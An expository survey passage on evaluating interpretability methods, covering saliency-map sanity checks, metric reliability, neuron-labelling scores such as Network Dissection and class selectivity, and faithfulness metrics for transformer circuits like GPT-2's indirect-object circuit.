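In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked only whether a map depends on the network at all. This can be tested without knowing the correct map, by changing the network drastically and seeing whether the map changes too.

The first test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down layer by layer until nothing learned was left. A variant randomised single layers and kept the rest. The second test trained a network on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise, and it got more than 95% of its training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones. The paper argued that if a map of a medical scan stayed the same when the training diagnoses were assigned at random, it could not have explained anything about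 the relation between scans and diagnoses.

They ran the weight test on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and both tests on smaller networks trained to recognise handwritten digits or clothing. They compared the maps by eye and with several measures of similarity, including the correlation between their rankings of the pixels.

Derivative maps changed substantially in both tests, as did maps from GradCAM, which makes a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network. Adebayo and colleagues judged that both methods had passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by GradCAM's. The maps from these two methods hardly changed in the weight test, whichever layers were random. In the label test, guided backpropagation's maps changed visibly but still highlighted most of the digit, so a viewer might have accepted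 them as explanations.

Integrated gradients fell in between, as did a method that multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value. In their maps of a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. The ranking of pixels by their absolute value in the map also stayed similar, but the signs became scrambled, and the correlation between the signed rankings dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Judging the same maps by eye and by that correlation would therefore lead to opposite conclusions.

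The maps that barely changed looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs neither a network nor training data. Adebayo and colleagues offered two explanations for such resemblances. The first is that methods that multiply by the pixel values let the original picture show through, especially if much of it is black, because black pixels have a value of zero and stay zero in the map. The second comes from their analysis of a network with a single layer of neurons, each taking a patch of 3 by 3 pixels as input. In this network, the derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby neurons are active. The same ones are active throughout an evenly coloured area, so the map is flat there. At an edge the pattern of active neurons changes and so does the map, even if the weights are random. Since edges often coincide with the outline of the object, such a map looks sensible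 to someone who expects the network to use the object.

Failing the test is strong evidence against using a method to find faults in a network, but passing proves much less. A program that coloured pixels at random, using the network's weights only as a random seed, would pass because new weights would give a new map. Adebayo and colleagues presented their tests as a way to rule methods out, but some later authors have taken a pass as evidence that a method works. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes the low similarity of its maps before and after randomisation to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

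Whether a saliency method fails a sanity check also depends on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape. The paper compares the maps of two trained networks, one that names the digit and one that names the shape, with those of a random network. Guided backpropagation also passed in this setting. It highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed from those of the random network. The paper finds no reason in these tests to prefer plain derivatives to guided backpropagation.

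The randomisation tests and ROAR also give conflicting results. Plain derivatives pass the randomisation tests but do worse than a random ranking in ROAR. On Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, the best method in ROAR was VarGrad applied to guided backpropagation, which lowered accuracy to 5.20%, compared with 9.23% for VarGrad applied to plain derivatives.

### How far the metrics and the methods disagree

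Psychologists distinguish a test's validity (whether it measures what it should) from its reliability (whether it gives consistent results). In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied this distinction to the metrics used to judge saliency maps. Nobody has the true saliency maps needed to check a metric's validity, but researchers can still check its reliability, and an unreliable metric cannot be valid.

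They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and compared four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 test pictures. They used two versions of the deletion score, one deleting the most important pixels first (where the score should be high) and the other the least important first (where it should be low). A third metric was the correlation between each pixel's importance and the change in output when they altered only that pixel. They tried both the average colour and a random colour as replacements for deleted pixels.

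When Tomsett and colleagues deleted the most important pixels first, the top method was derivatives multiplied by pixel values if they filled in the average colour, and SHAP, a method based on game theory, if they filled in random colours. Deleting the least important pixels first roughly reversed the ranking, and the edge detector, which uses no information about the network, was now among the best. They explained that an edge detector gives low importance to large areas of even colour, and painting those areas with the average colour removes little that the network uses.

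The metrics were also inconsistent from one picture to the next. Tomsett and colleagues used a statistic that equals 1 if every picture produces the same ranking of methods and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value here was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, which nearly always ranked first or last. For SHAP maps, the correlation between the single-pixel metric and the main deletion score was 0.00. The experiment used one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues warned against generalising the figures. Still, it shows that such inconsistency can happen, and that a paper reporting only the average score from one version of one metric would not reveal it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to these methods, still recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree.

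People who use the maps also face the problem that different methods disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain one prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. One recalled that a past bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. Almost all the interviewees said that importance values from different methods were not directly comparable. LIME, a popular method, reports the coefficients of a simple model fitted to the network's outputs, while SHAP reports shares of a probability.

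Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods to tables of data, news articles and photographs. For photographs, the rank correlation between the maps of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, while LIME and a version of SHAP, applied to larger patches of the image, had a correlation of about 0.90. Both LIME and SHAP fit a simple model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the input. Methods may therefore agree only because they share assumptions, and disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong, since they may measure different things. When Krishna and colleagues asked users how they resolved such disagreements, in 86% of the answers they either relied on a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know.

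### Can there be a benchmark without ground truth?

Freiesleben and König think that researchers in explainable AI copied benchmarks from the rest of machine learning without what made them work there. They say researchers define a formal property with little argument for why it matters, design a method that does well on it, and then use the same standard to judge older methods designed for other purposes. They argue that such benchmarks "lose their justification" and become "advertisement space". They name no papers, so their account is hard to check, but Nauta's review and the others do describe a field in which each paper used its own metric.

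Freiesleben and König, like Lipton, hold that different aims call for different explanations, and they reject the idea of a single best method. If a program refuses someone a loan partly because of age, an explanation meant to help that person get a loan next time should leave age out, but one meant to support a discrimination complaint may need to mention it. They advise researchers either to replace benchmarks with qualitative evaluation or to define each benchmark by a purpose, so that how well an explanation serves that purpose provides a kind of ground truth.

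Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, accepted that no common ground truth exists, because an engineer and a driver want different explanations of a self-driving car. They proposed measuring three properties separately: how well an explanation generalises, how faithful it is to the system, and how useful people find it. This avoids mixing faithfulness with plausibility but leaves open how to measure faithfulness. For explanations of single predictions, they pointed to the usual tests of deleting or altering the input.

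Zhang and colleagues wanted a stricter standard and took one from game theory. The Shapley value of a pixel is the average change in the network's output when that pixel is added to those already present, averaged over all the orders in which the pixels could be added. Shapley values are the only way to divide the output among the pixels that satisfies a certain list of reasonable-sounding conditions. Calculating them exactly for a photograph takes too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues estimated them and measured how far other methods departed from the estimates. They argued that the standard was impartial because layer-wise relevance propagation came closer to it than a method designed to approximate Shapley values.

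That result shows that the metric does not automatically score related methods higher, but it does not show that the Shapley value is the right answer. In the five-pixel example, the two eyes and the nose each have a Shapley value of exactly 0.3, so by this standard neither Map A nor Map B is better. The estimate also requires running the network on photographs with most of their pixels replaced by an average colour, which brings back the problem of unnatural pictures.

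Rawal and colleagues tried to avoid that problem. They argue that a metric should depend only on how the model behaves on real data, and should be able to give different results for different inputs and models. Their own metric, AXE, takes the features that an explanation ranks highest and uses the other examples in the dataset to check how well those features alone predict the model's output. It needs no altered inputs and no correct answer supplied by people. In their tests, it could detect explanations doctored to hide a model's use of a protected attribute such as race. They designed it for tabular data and yes-or-no predictions. One weakness is that a feature can predict a model's output without the model using it. If a diabetes model relied only on blood sugar, body weight would still predict its output to some extent, since the two tend to be correlated.

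Shanklin and colleagues come closest to a reconciliation. They expect many metrics of faithfulness and propose choosing among them according to how the explanation will be used. Their example is a US rule requiring lenders that refuse credit to state the "principal reasons". Official guidance requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, and gives examples of how to choose them, such as comparing the applicant with people who barely passed. This guidance settles some of the choices in designing a metric. When Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers had proposed for writing these statements of reasons, they found that the lending context justified some of the procedure's design choices and left others open.

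This is close to Freiesleben and König's second option. It would make scores comparable among methods with the same purpose, which is more than most papers achieved, but not across the whole field.

### Random networks as a null model

The idea behind the randomisation tests has spread well beyond saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The neuroscientists had tested thousands of points without correcting for the number of tests, so some gave a positive result by chance.

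A network with random weights can serve the same purpose as the salmon. It is one of the few cases in which researchers know part of the right answer, because the network has learned nothing. In the paper's experiment, 300 film reviews were passed through BERT, a language model, after its weights had been randomised. Many combinations of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off the activations, also predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance. The paper cites similar results for saliency maps, several ways of analysing internal activations, and circuit discovery.

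Correcting for multiple tests removes the weak correlations, as it did for the salmon. The probe is a harder case because random weights scramble a text without erasing it, so the activations still contain some information about sentiment. The mistake is to report this as evidence that the network computes sentiment. The paper therefore recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and comparing it with a null model, a version of the network that lacks the supposed mechanism. Researchers can randomise all the weights or only one block of layers, or use a copy saved partway through training, depending on which alternative they want to exclude. With probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

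The paper calls this a low bar. It is more concerned that incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well, as happens when more than one circuit accounts for one behaviour. For saliency maps, it cites images that researchers have altered to change the map almost at will while the output stays the same. Comparison with a random network can expose an explanation that would also appear for the random network, but it cannot decide between two conflicting explanations that both pass this test.

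## No agreed quantity: what it meant to understand a neuron

A researcher who calls a neuron a "dog detector" could mean that dogs activate it more than anything else does, that it is active on the part of a picture where the dog is, or that the network needs it to recognise dogs. A neuron can fit one of these descriptions but not the others. Between 2015 and 2023 researchers devised several ways to quantify such claims, but the results often disagreed because the methods measured different properties.

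### Pictures without a number

The oldest method, describing the photographs that most activate a neuron or an image synthesised to activate it, produces no number. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, cite more than a dozen works on single neurons that based their claims on such pictures or other qualitative evidence, including *Zoom In* and the paper by Zeiler and Fergus. They object that such claims are hard to prove wrong and that the pictures can mislead. For example, if a neuron responds to random static, a program may synthesise a plain grey square for it, which looks nothing like the images that normally activate it.

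One easy way to score a neuron's label is to count how many of the neuron's top images fit it. One group took the 60 images that activated a neuron most and asked people what the relevant patches showed. If 50 of the 60 showed lamps, the neuron scored 50/60, or 0.83, and the group called any neuron that scored above 0.75 an "object detector". But the score doesn't measure how the neuron responds to images outside the top 60, so in a collection with 1,000 photographs of lamps, the neuron could score 0.83 and still not respond to the other 950.

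Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested whether about 5,000 neurons in AlexNet acted as object detectors, using the 721,536 photographs the network had classified correctly. Even the most selective neurons were poor detectors. They missed many pictures of their supposed object, were often active for other objects, or did both.

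### Class selectivity

A second measure uses every picture in a test set. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the category that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation for the other categories. A neuron that responds equally to all categories scores 0, and one that responds to only one category scores 1.

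The formula gives high scores to neurons that match the network's output categories. A neuron that detects fur could help identify a hundred kinds of animal and still get a low score. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that a neuron with a little information about every category would score low, and they did not measure selectivity for features such as fur or curves. High scores can also mislead, because a few very strong activations can raise a category's average even if the neuron does not respond to most pictures in it. Gale and colleagues found that this index, like the count of top images, made neurons look more selective than they were.

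### Overlap with a list of concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared neurons with a fixed vocabulary of concepts. The team assembled Broden, a set of photographs labelled with more than a thousand concepts, covering scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. Each neuron studied is applied across the whole image, so it has a separate activation at every position.

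The procedure first finds the level that a neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection, and marks the areas above that level. It then compares the marked pixels with the pixels that carry a given label:

overlap = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both)

If the overlap for some concept is above 0.04, the neuron counts as a detector for it. If several concepts pass, the procedure keeps the best match. The score for a whole layer is the number of different concepts its neurons detect.

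Bau and colleagues called the overlap score "comparable across networks", and it meets several of the conditions for a comparable measure. The data and the formula are fixed, and anyone can apply them to a new image classifier. Bau and colleagues also provided a baseline by replacing the 256 neurons of one AlexNet layer with 256 random mixtures of those neurons. The mixtures held the same information, so a suitably adjusted next layer would give the same outputs, but they matched 80% fewer concepts. Later papers from other groups used the procedure with the same threshold, including *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) and *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025). The 2025 paper reports 269 different concepts for one set of detectors in a ResNet18.

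It is less clear how well the score measures understanding. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, warns that a neuron that matches a concept missing from Broden will score badly, even if the concept is obvious to a person. Bau and colleagues asked people whether the automatic labels described AlexNet's neurons, considering only neurons that people could already interpret. People accepted 71% of the labels in the last of the five layers tested but 37% in the first, where Broden had too few terms for simple patterns.

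The threshold is also low. At an overlap of 0.04, the neuron and the concept share only 4% of the area that either covers. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that only a small fraction of neurons pass even this test in ResNet, the network Bau and colleagues ranked as most interpretable. Bau and colleagues had found that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the order of the networks, so, as with ImageNet accuracy, the ranking may be more trustworthy than the numbers. But the number of detectors in a layer also depends on the layer's size. When Bau and colleagues widened an AlexNet layer from 256 neurons to 768, many more concepts appeared, although the network classified scenes no better.

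### Removing a neuron, or predicting it

Neither selectivity nor overlap shows whether the network uses the neuron. For that, researchers ablate it and record the loss of accuracy:

importance = accuracy of the whole network − accuracy without the neuron

The result of ablating a neuron depends on what value replaces its activation. Morcos and colleagues used zero, after finding that using the neuron's average activation hurt the network's performance more, but Wang and colleagues used averages for their circuit in GPT-2 small. Two groups could therefore ablate the same neuron and report different scores.

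Another approach treats understanding as the ability to predict. People look at some pictures that activate a neuron strongly and others that activate it weakly, then predict which of two new pictures activates it more. The score is the share of correct answers, and random guessing gives 50%.

In 2023 researchers at OpenAI used a language model instead of people to describe neurons. They gave GPT-4 passages of text together with the activations of a neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and had it write a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only the description to guess the neuron's activation at each token of a text. The score was based on the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. This let researchers score very large numbers of neurons by the same procedure. But a low score could mean that the description is wrong, that GPT-4 is bad at applying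 it, or that the neuron has no short description.

### One invented neuron, four scores

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into ten categories, including "fire engine", and one of its neurons responds to emergency lights. The neuron's average activation is 3.8 for fire engines and 0.2 for the other nine categories, none of which includes vehicles with these lights.

To compute the overlap, a researcher runs the network on a labelled collection of images totalling 10 million pixels, so the most active 0.5% is 50,000 pixels. The list of concepts includes "fire engine" but not "emergency light". Fire engines cover 40,000 pixels, and the neuron marks 2,400 of those pixels, where the lights are. Its other marks fall on police cars, ambulances and bright objects.

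The researcher then ablates the neuron. Accuracy barely changes, because other neurons respond to ladders and red paint. Volunteers then look at the photographs that activate the neuron most, notice the lights at once, and predict its response to new pictures almost perfectly.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | (3.8 − 0.2) / (3.8 + 0.2) | 0.90, close to the maximum of 1 |
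| Overlap with "fire engine" | 2,400 / (50,000 + 40,000 − 2,400) | 0.027, below the threshold of 0.04 |
| Loss of accuracy after ablation | 90.0% − 89.9% | 0.1 percentage points |
| Correct predictions by people | 95 of 100 | 95%, where guessing gives 50% |

Each of these numbers is correct, but a reader who saw only one could not guess the others. The overlap score also depends on which concepts happen to be on the list. Suppose someone adds "emergency light", such lights cover 30,000 pixels, and the neuron marks 20,000 of them. The overlap becomes 20,000 / 60,000, or 0.33, and the same neuron passes easily.

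### Are selective neurons important?

Morcos and colleagues ablated neurons in three image classifiers and compared each neuron's selectivity with the damage its removal caused. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage, though nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective neurons did no more harm than removing others.

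They also asked how a network's reliance on single neurons relates to generalisation, meaning its accuracy on new pictures. They trained 200 networks of one design on CIFAR-10, and the five that generalised best withstood the removal of neurons better than the five that generalised worst. Batch normalization, a common training technique that rescales activations and usually improves generalisation, made neurons less selective.

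Bau and colleagues had seen something similar with their own measure. Batch normalization reduced the number of concept detectors while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. But the two groups seemed to disagree about how larger numbers of detectors relate to performance. Bau and colleagues found that networks with more object detectors were better at recognising human actions in photographs, which suggests that interpretable neurons go with good performance. Morcos and colleagues suspected that the larger networks had more detectors simply because they had more neurons. They also wrote that it was difficult to compare the finding with their own results. The two groups had used such different data and ways of evaluating selectivity that neither could use the other's numbers to settle the question.

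Ablating one neuron at a time can miss neurons that matter. If two neurons do the same job, removing either changes little, so both look unimportant. This may be why earlier experiments gave conflicting results. One group repeated the single-neuron tests and confirmed that selectivity did not predict importance, but when it removed many neurons together, selectivity seemed to help. Another group found that removing a selective neuron could lower accuracy on some categories and raise it on others, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged.

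Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided ablation by changing how networks learn. Training normally minimises the classification error. They added a term:

quantity to minimise = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selective neurons, and a positive α rewards them. For each value of α, 20 copies of a ResNet18 were trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. With α at −1, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22, while accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. Selectivity could fall to 0.12 before accuracy dropped back to its original level. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, eventually to about 25%.

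A network might pass this test by moving its selectivity into combinations of neurons, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations they could find. These had become less selective too. The experiment is good evidence that image classifiers don't need neurons devoted to single categories, and it undermines the use of selectivity as a sign that a neuron is important. It does not show that the selective neurons in an ordinary network do nothing, so it is no reason to stop studying them.

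### The sentiment neuron

The best-known single neuron in a language model has also received both high and low scores. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte of text, roughly one character. The network had one layer of 4,096 neurons, whose values it updated as it read. The training did not use labels for which reviews were favourable, but one neuron came to track whether a review was positive or negative. Radford and colleagues could classify film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy by checking only whether that neuron's final value was above a threshold. A classifier that used all 4,096 neurons reached 92.88%. They inferred that this one neuron held almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

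The inference doesn't follow, since other neurons could hold the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested it by training new classifiers with and without the neuron. Their accuracies on two collections of film reviews were:

| Neurons available to the classifier | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 92.28% | 91.76% |
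| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.77% | 91.87% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 91.46% | 88.52% |

They also drew 1,000 random groups of 100 neurons, and on the Treebank most of these groups beat the sentiment neuron. This shows that information about sentiment is spread widely through the layer, but it doesn't make the neuron ordinary, because each group had 100 neurons.

Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from a classifier's input but left the language model intact, so their result is weak evidence of what the language model would do without it. Leavitt and Morcos nevertheless cited the experiment, in their paper on falsifiability, as showing that ablation hardly affects the network's ability to detect sentiment. Radford and colleagues had better evidence of the neuron's role in the model. The model wrote favourable reviews when they held the neuron at a positive value and mostly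 unfavourable ones when they held it at a negative value. The neuron thus predicts sentiment well and can be used to control the sentiment of the text, but a classifier can do without it. Whether that makes it "the sentiment neuron" depends on what a researcher wants to know.

### A meaning that changed with the dataset

All of these scores also depend on the inputs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched sentences from four sources for those that most activated certain neurons in the language model BERT. A "neuron" here is one of the 768 numbers with which BERT's last layer summarises a sentence. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In a sample from novels, they described characters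 taking out documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who used only one source would have found a clear pattern and labelled the neuron with confidence.

Pairs of annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples and 14% of the random sets, so they were not simply imagining patterns. But each neuron averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT places similar sentences close together, and that each source fills its own region of BERT's space. A neuron's top examples from one source are therefore often close together and share a topic, even if the neuron does not encode that topic.

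Some neurons may be less prone to this. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to a particular next word probably behave more consistently, and it draws its examples from more varied text.

Random mixtures of neurons looked just as meaningful as the neurons themselves, with annotators finding patterns in 82% of the sets, which suggests that single neurons aren't special. Network Dissection had suggested that they are, because random mixtures matched 80% fewer concepts. The results may differ because one network classifies pictures and the other reads text. They may equally differ because Bau and colleagues counted only matches with a fixed list, while the annotators could report any pattern they noticed. Nobody can tell which from the two papers, because they used different networks and different measures.

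### The neuron may be the wrong unit

A deeper problem is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Network Dissection found examples, including a neuron in GoogLeNet that was active on both white, egg-shaped objects and jet aircraft. Because the procedure keeps only the best-matching concept, it counts such a neuron as a detector for one thing and leaves its other response out of the score.

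A network can also do the reverse and spread one concept over many neurons, an idea Barez and colleagues trace to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. If both are common, the share of neurons with a label is a poor measure of how much researchers understand. They could label every neuron and miss the concepts that exist only in combinations of neurons. They could also understand a network well by studying those combinations, while most of its neurons remain unlabelled.

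Researchers also meant different things by "neuron". Morcos and colleagues averaged a neuron's activations over the whole image, Bau and colleagues kept a value for each position, and Bolukbasi and colleagues used one coordinate of the vector representing a sentence. These choices suited the networks they studied but made their results even harder to compare.

### One human test for nine models

Comparison was still possible. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave the same human test to nine image classifiers to find out whether neurons had become easier to understand as networks grew larger and learned from more data. The oldest classifier, GoogLeNet, was from almost a decade earlier.

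Zimmermann and colleagues chose 84 neurons at random from each network. For each neuron, a participant saw nine pictures that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then had to pick which of two new photographs activated it more. The example pictures were photographs in one version of the test and synthesised images in the other. At least 63 people took part for each network and version, and 30 different people judged each neuron. After excluding careless answers, the researchers had 76,000 responses.

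With photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant, and none of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. The synthesised images helped less than photographs in every network tested with both. Most neuron studies lacked this kind of comparison, in which two methods are tested on the same neurons and the score for guessing is known.

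The result also conflicts with Network Dissection, which had ranked ResNet above GoogLeNet, so as of 2023 the two studies gave different answers about which design was easier to interpret. The different measures may not be the only reason, because the studies also used different versions of ResNet and different layers.

The score of 80% depended on an easy task. The two new photographs were among those that activated the neuron most and least in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks with slightly less extreme photographs, scores dropped sharply. With synthesised examples, they fell almost to chance. The neurons that people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder versions. A score on this test therefore means little unless everyone agrees how extreme the photographs should be, and no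 version is obviously the right one.

Cost is a weaker explanation for why the test did not become a standard measure. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons would cost about $25,000, and they released their data so that others could develop an automatic substitute. But they also calculated that about 84 neurons were enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points between networks. At $2.79 per participant, paying 63 people would cost about $176. Many laboratories could have afforded that for each new network or method, though they could not have afforded to test every neuron or every step of a training run.

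Agreement on a measure was probably harder to get than money. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote that the field had "no clear gold standard" and acknowledged that their own test assumes networks store features in single neurons. Researchers who doubted that assumption had little reason to report scores on the test. By mid-2024, many of them were studying large language models with sparse autoencoders, which replace a layer's neurons with a larger set of learned units. Sparse autoencoders later got their own benchmarks.

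## A different metric in each paper: how circuits were scored

Researchers who studied circuits usually reported numbers, most often the share of a model's performance that a circuit could reproduce without the rest of the model. Different groups computed this share in different ways, so readers could not reliably use it to rank circuits. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of research on the internal causes of model behaviour, finds that most studies used ad hoc evaluations, which made it hard to measure progress or compare techniques.

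### The indirect object circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model is the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. It completes the sentence about Mary and John with the indirect object, "Mary". The researchers generated many such sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. They measured performance with logits, the raw scores a language model gives every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. Their metric, the logit difference, was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. It averaged 3.56 for the whole model, a difference at which the correct name is about 35 times as probable as the other.

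The circuit's 26 attention heads fall into seven classes. When the researchers ablated all three heads that copy the correct name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. The circuit includes eight of these backup heads, as well as two heads that lower the score of the correct name.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit against three criteria. The first, faithfulness, requires the circuit to perform about as well as the whole model. When they ablated every head outside the circuit, the average logit difference dropped by 0.46, from 3.56 to 3.10. Later authors call the result the logit difference recovered:

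logit difference recovered = circuit's logit difference / whole model's logit difference = 3.10 / 3.56 = 87%

A faithful circuit may still leave out much of what the model uses. Suppose a model has two identical circuits for a task and either is sufficient. One of them alone would be perfectly faithful, but it would be only half of the mechanism. Completeness is meant to catch this. Researchers ablate the same set of heads, K, in the circuit and in the whole model, and compare the results:

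incompleteness = | performance of the circuit without K − performance of the model without K |

This number should be small for every K. Since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small values. But the circuit failed the hardest test of completeness, in which they searched for the worst sets by adding one head at a time. This search found values of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The paper also reports a separate figure of 87% for how well the circuit performs.

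Minimality requires every head in the circuit to be necessary. For each head, the researchers looked for other heads to ablate first so that removing this one would make a difference. Every head passed, though removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads and the two opposing heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the whole model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so faithfulness alone would have ranked the less complete explanation higher. The simpler circuit did worse on completeness for random sets and whole classes, but both circuits did about equally badly in the search for the worst sets. Few circuit papers of the time reported both a baseline and a failed test, as this one did. But nobody had scored an earlier circuit on these criteria, so the results could not show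 whether the field had advanced.

### Six choices behind one percentage

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, asked how far a score like 87% depends on the circuit and how far on the way researchers compute it. They identified six choices that anyone who tests a circuit by ablation has to make:

1. Granularity: which parts of the model count as units. They can be whole layers, attention heads, single neurons or something finer.
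2. Component: whether to replace a node (everything a part outputs), an edge (what one part passes to one later part) or a path (a chain of edges from input to output).
3. Replacement value: zero, random noise, the part's average activation, or a resampled value, meaning its activation on another prompt.
4. Token positions: whether to treat a head as one unit throughout the sentence or to include it in the circuit only at certain words.
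5. Direction: whether to run the model on a normal prompt and destroy information, or to run it on a corrupted prompt, for instance one with different names, and restore activations from the normal one.
6. Set: whether to replace the activations of the circuit itself or of everything outside it.

The choice of units alone affects what the 87% means. Wang and colleagues counted only attention heads and left all the neuron layers in place. The model could not do the task when they ablated every neuron layer after the first, so the 26 heads do not produce the 87% by themselves.

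The direction of an intervention and the set of components it targets together determine what a good result looks like. If researchers ablate everything outside a good circuit, the model should still perform well. If they run the model on a corrupted prompt and restore only the circuit, performance should return. Researchers have used both tests to measure faithfulness, but they are not equivalent. In the ablation test, information about the original names can reach the output only through the circuit, while in the restoration test it can also leave the circuit and travel through other parts of the model.

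Miller and colleagues compared the procedures of seven earlier papers. The table gives the procedure each paper used to test its circuit, which sometimes differed from the one it used to find the circuit.

| Subject and year | Units | Component | Replacement value | Token positions | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias, 2020 | Heads, neurons | Node | Resampled | All | Restore the circuit |
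| Factual recall, 2022 | Layers | Node | Resampled | Specific | Restore the circuit |
| Indirect objects, 2022 | Heads | Node | Average | Specific | Ablate the rest |
| Automatic circuit discovery, 2023 | Heads, neuron layers | Edge | Resampled | All | Ablate the rest |
| Python documentation, 2023 | Heads | Node | Resampled | All | Restore the circuit |
| Comparing numbers, 2023 | Heads, neuron layers | Path | Resampled | All | Ablate the rest |
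| Athletes' sports, 2023 | Heads, neuron layers | Path | Resampled | Specific | Ablate the rest |

No two rows are the same. The papers also measured the model's output differently. Some used the logit difference, and others used the share of correct answers. The paper on automatic discovery used the KL divergence, which measures how much the circuit's probabilities for all possible tokens differ from the model's.

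### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues rescored the indirect object circuit in several ways and found that the score depended on the ablation procedure. Its discoverers had described the circuit as a set of edges but had tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating edges gave substantially higher scores. Replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, although the difference was statistically clear only for nodes. Scores were also lower when the researchers ablated at every token position instead of using the positions specified for the circuit.

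The version with edges and specific positions matches the original claim about the circuit best, and its median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit favors the correct name more strongly than the whole model does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out parts of the model that suppress the correct answer. Miller and colleagues suggest that the circuit's discoverers would have been much less confident in it if they had seen such scores, and might have included different edges.

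Even minor details changed the score. It rose with the number of sentences used to compute the average activations (the original test used about seven per template), and it was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence ("John and Mary … John") than when it came second.

Another detail is the order of averaging. Suppose there are only two prompts. The whole model's logit differences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3.2 and 1.5. Researchers can average first and then divide, or divide first and then average:

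Ratio of means: (3.2 + 1.5) / (4 + 1) = 94%

Mean of ratios: (3.2 / 4 + 1.5 / 1) / 2 = (80% + 150%) / 2 = 115%

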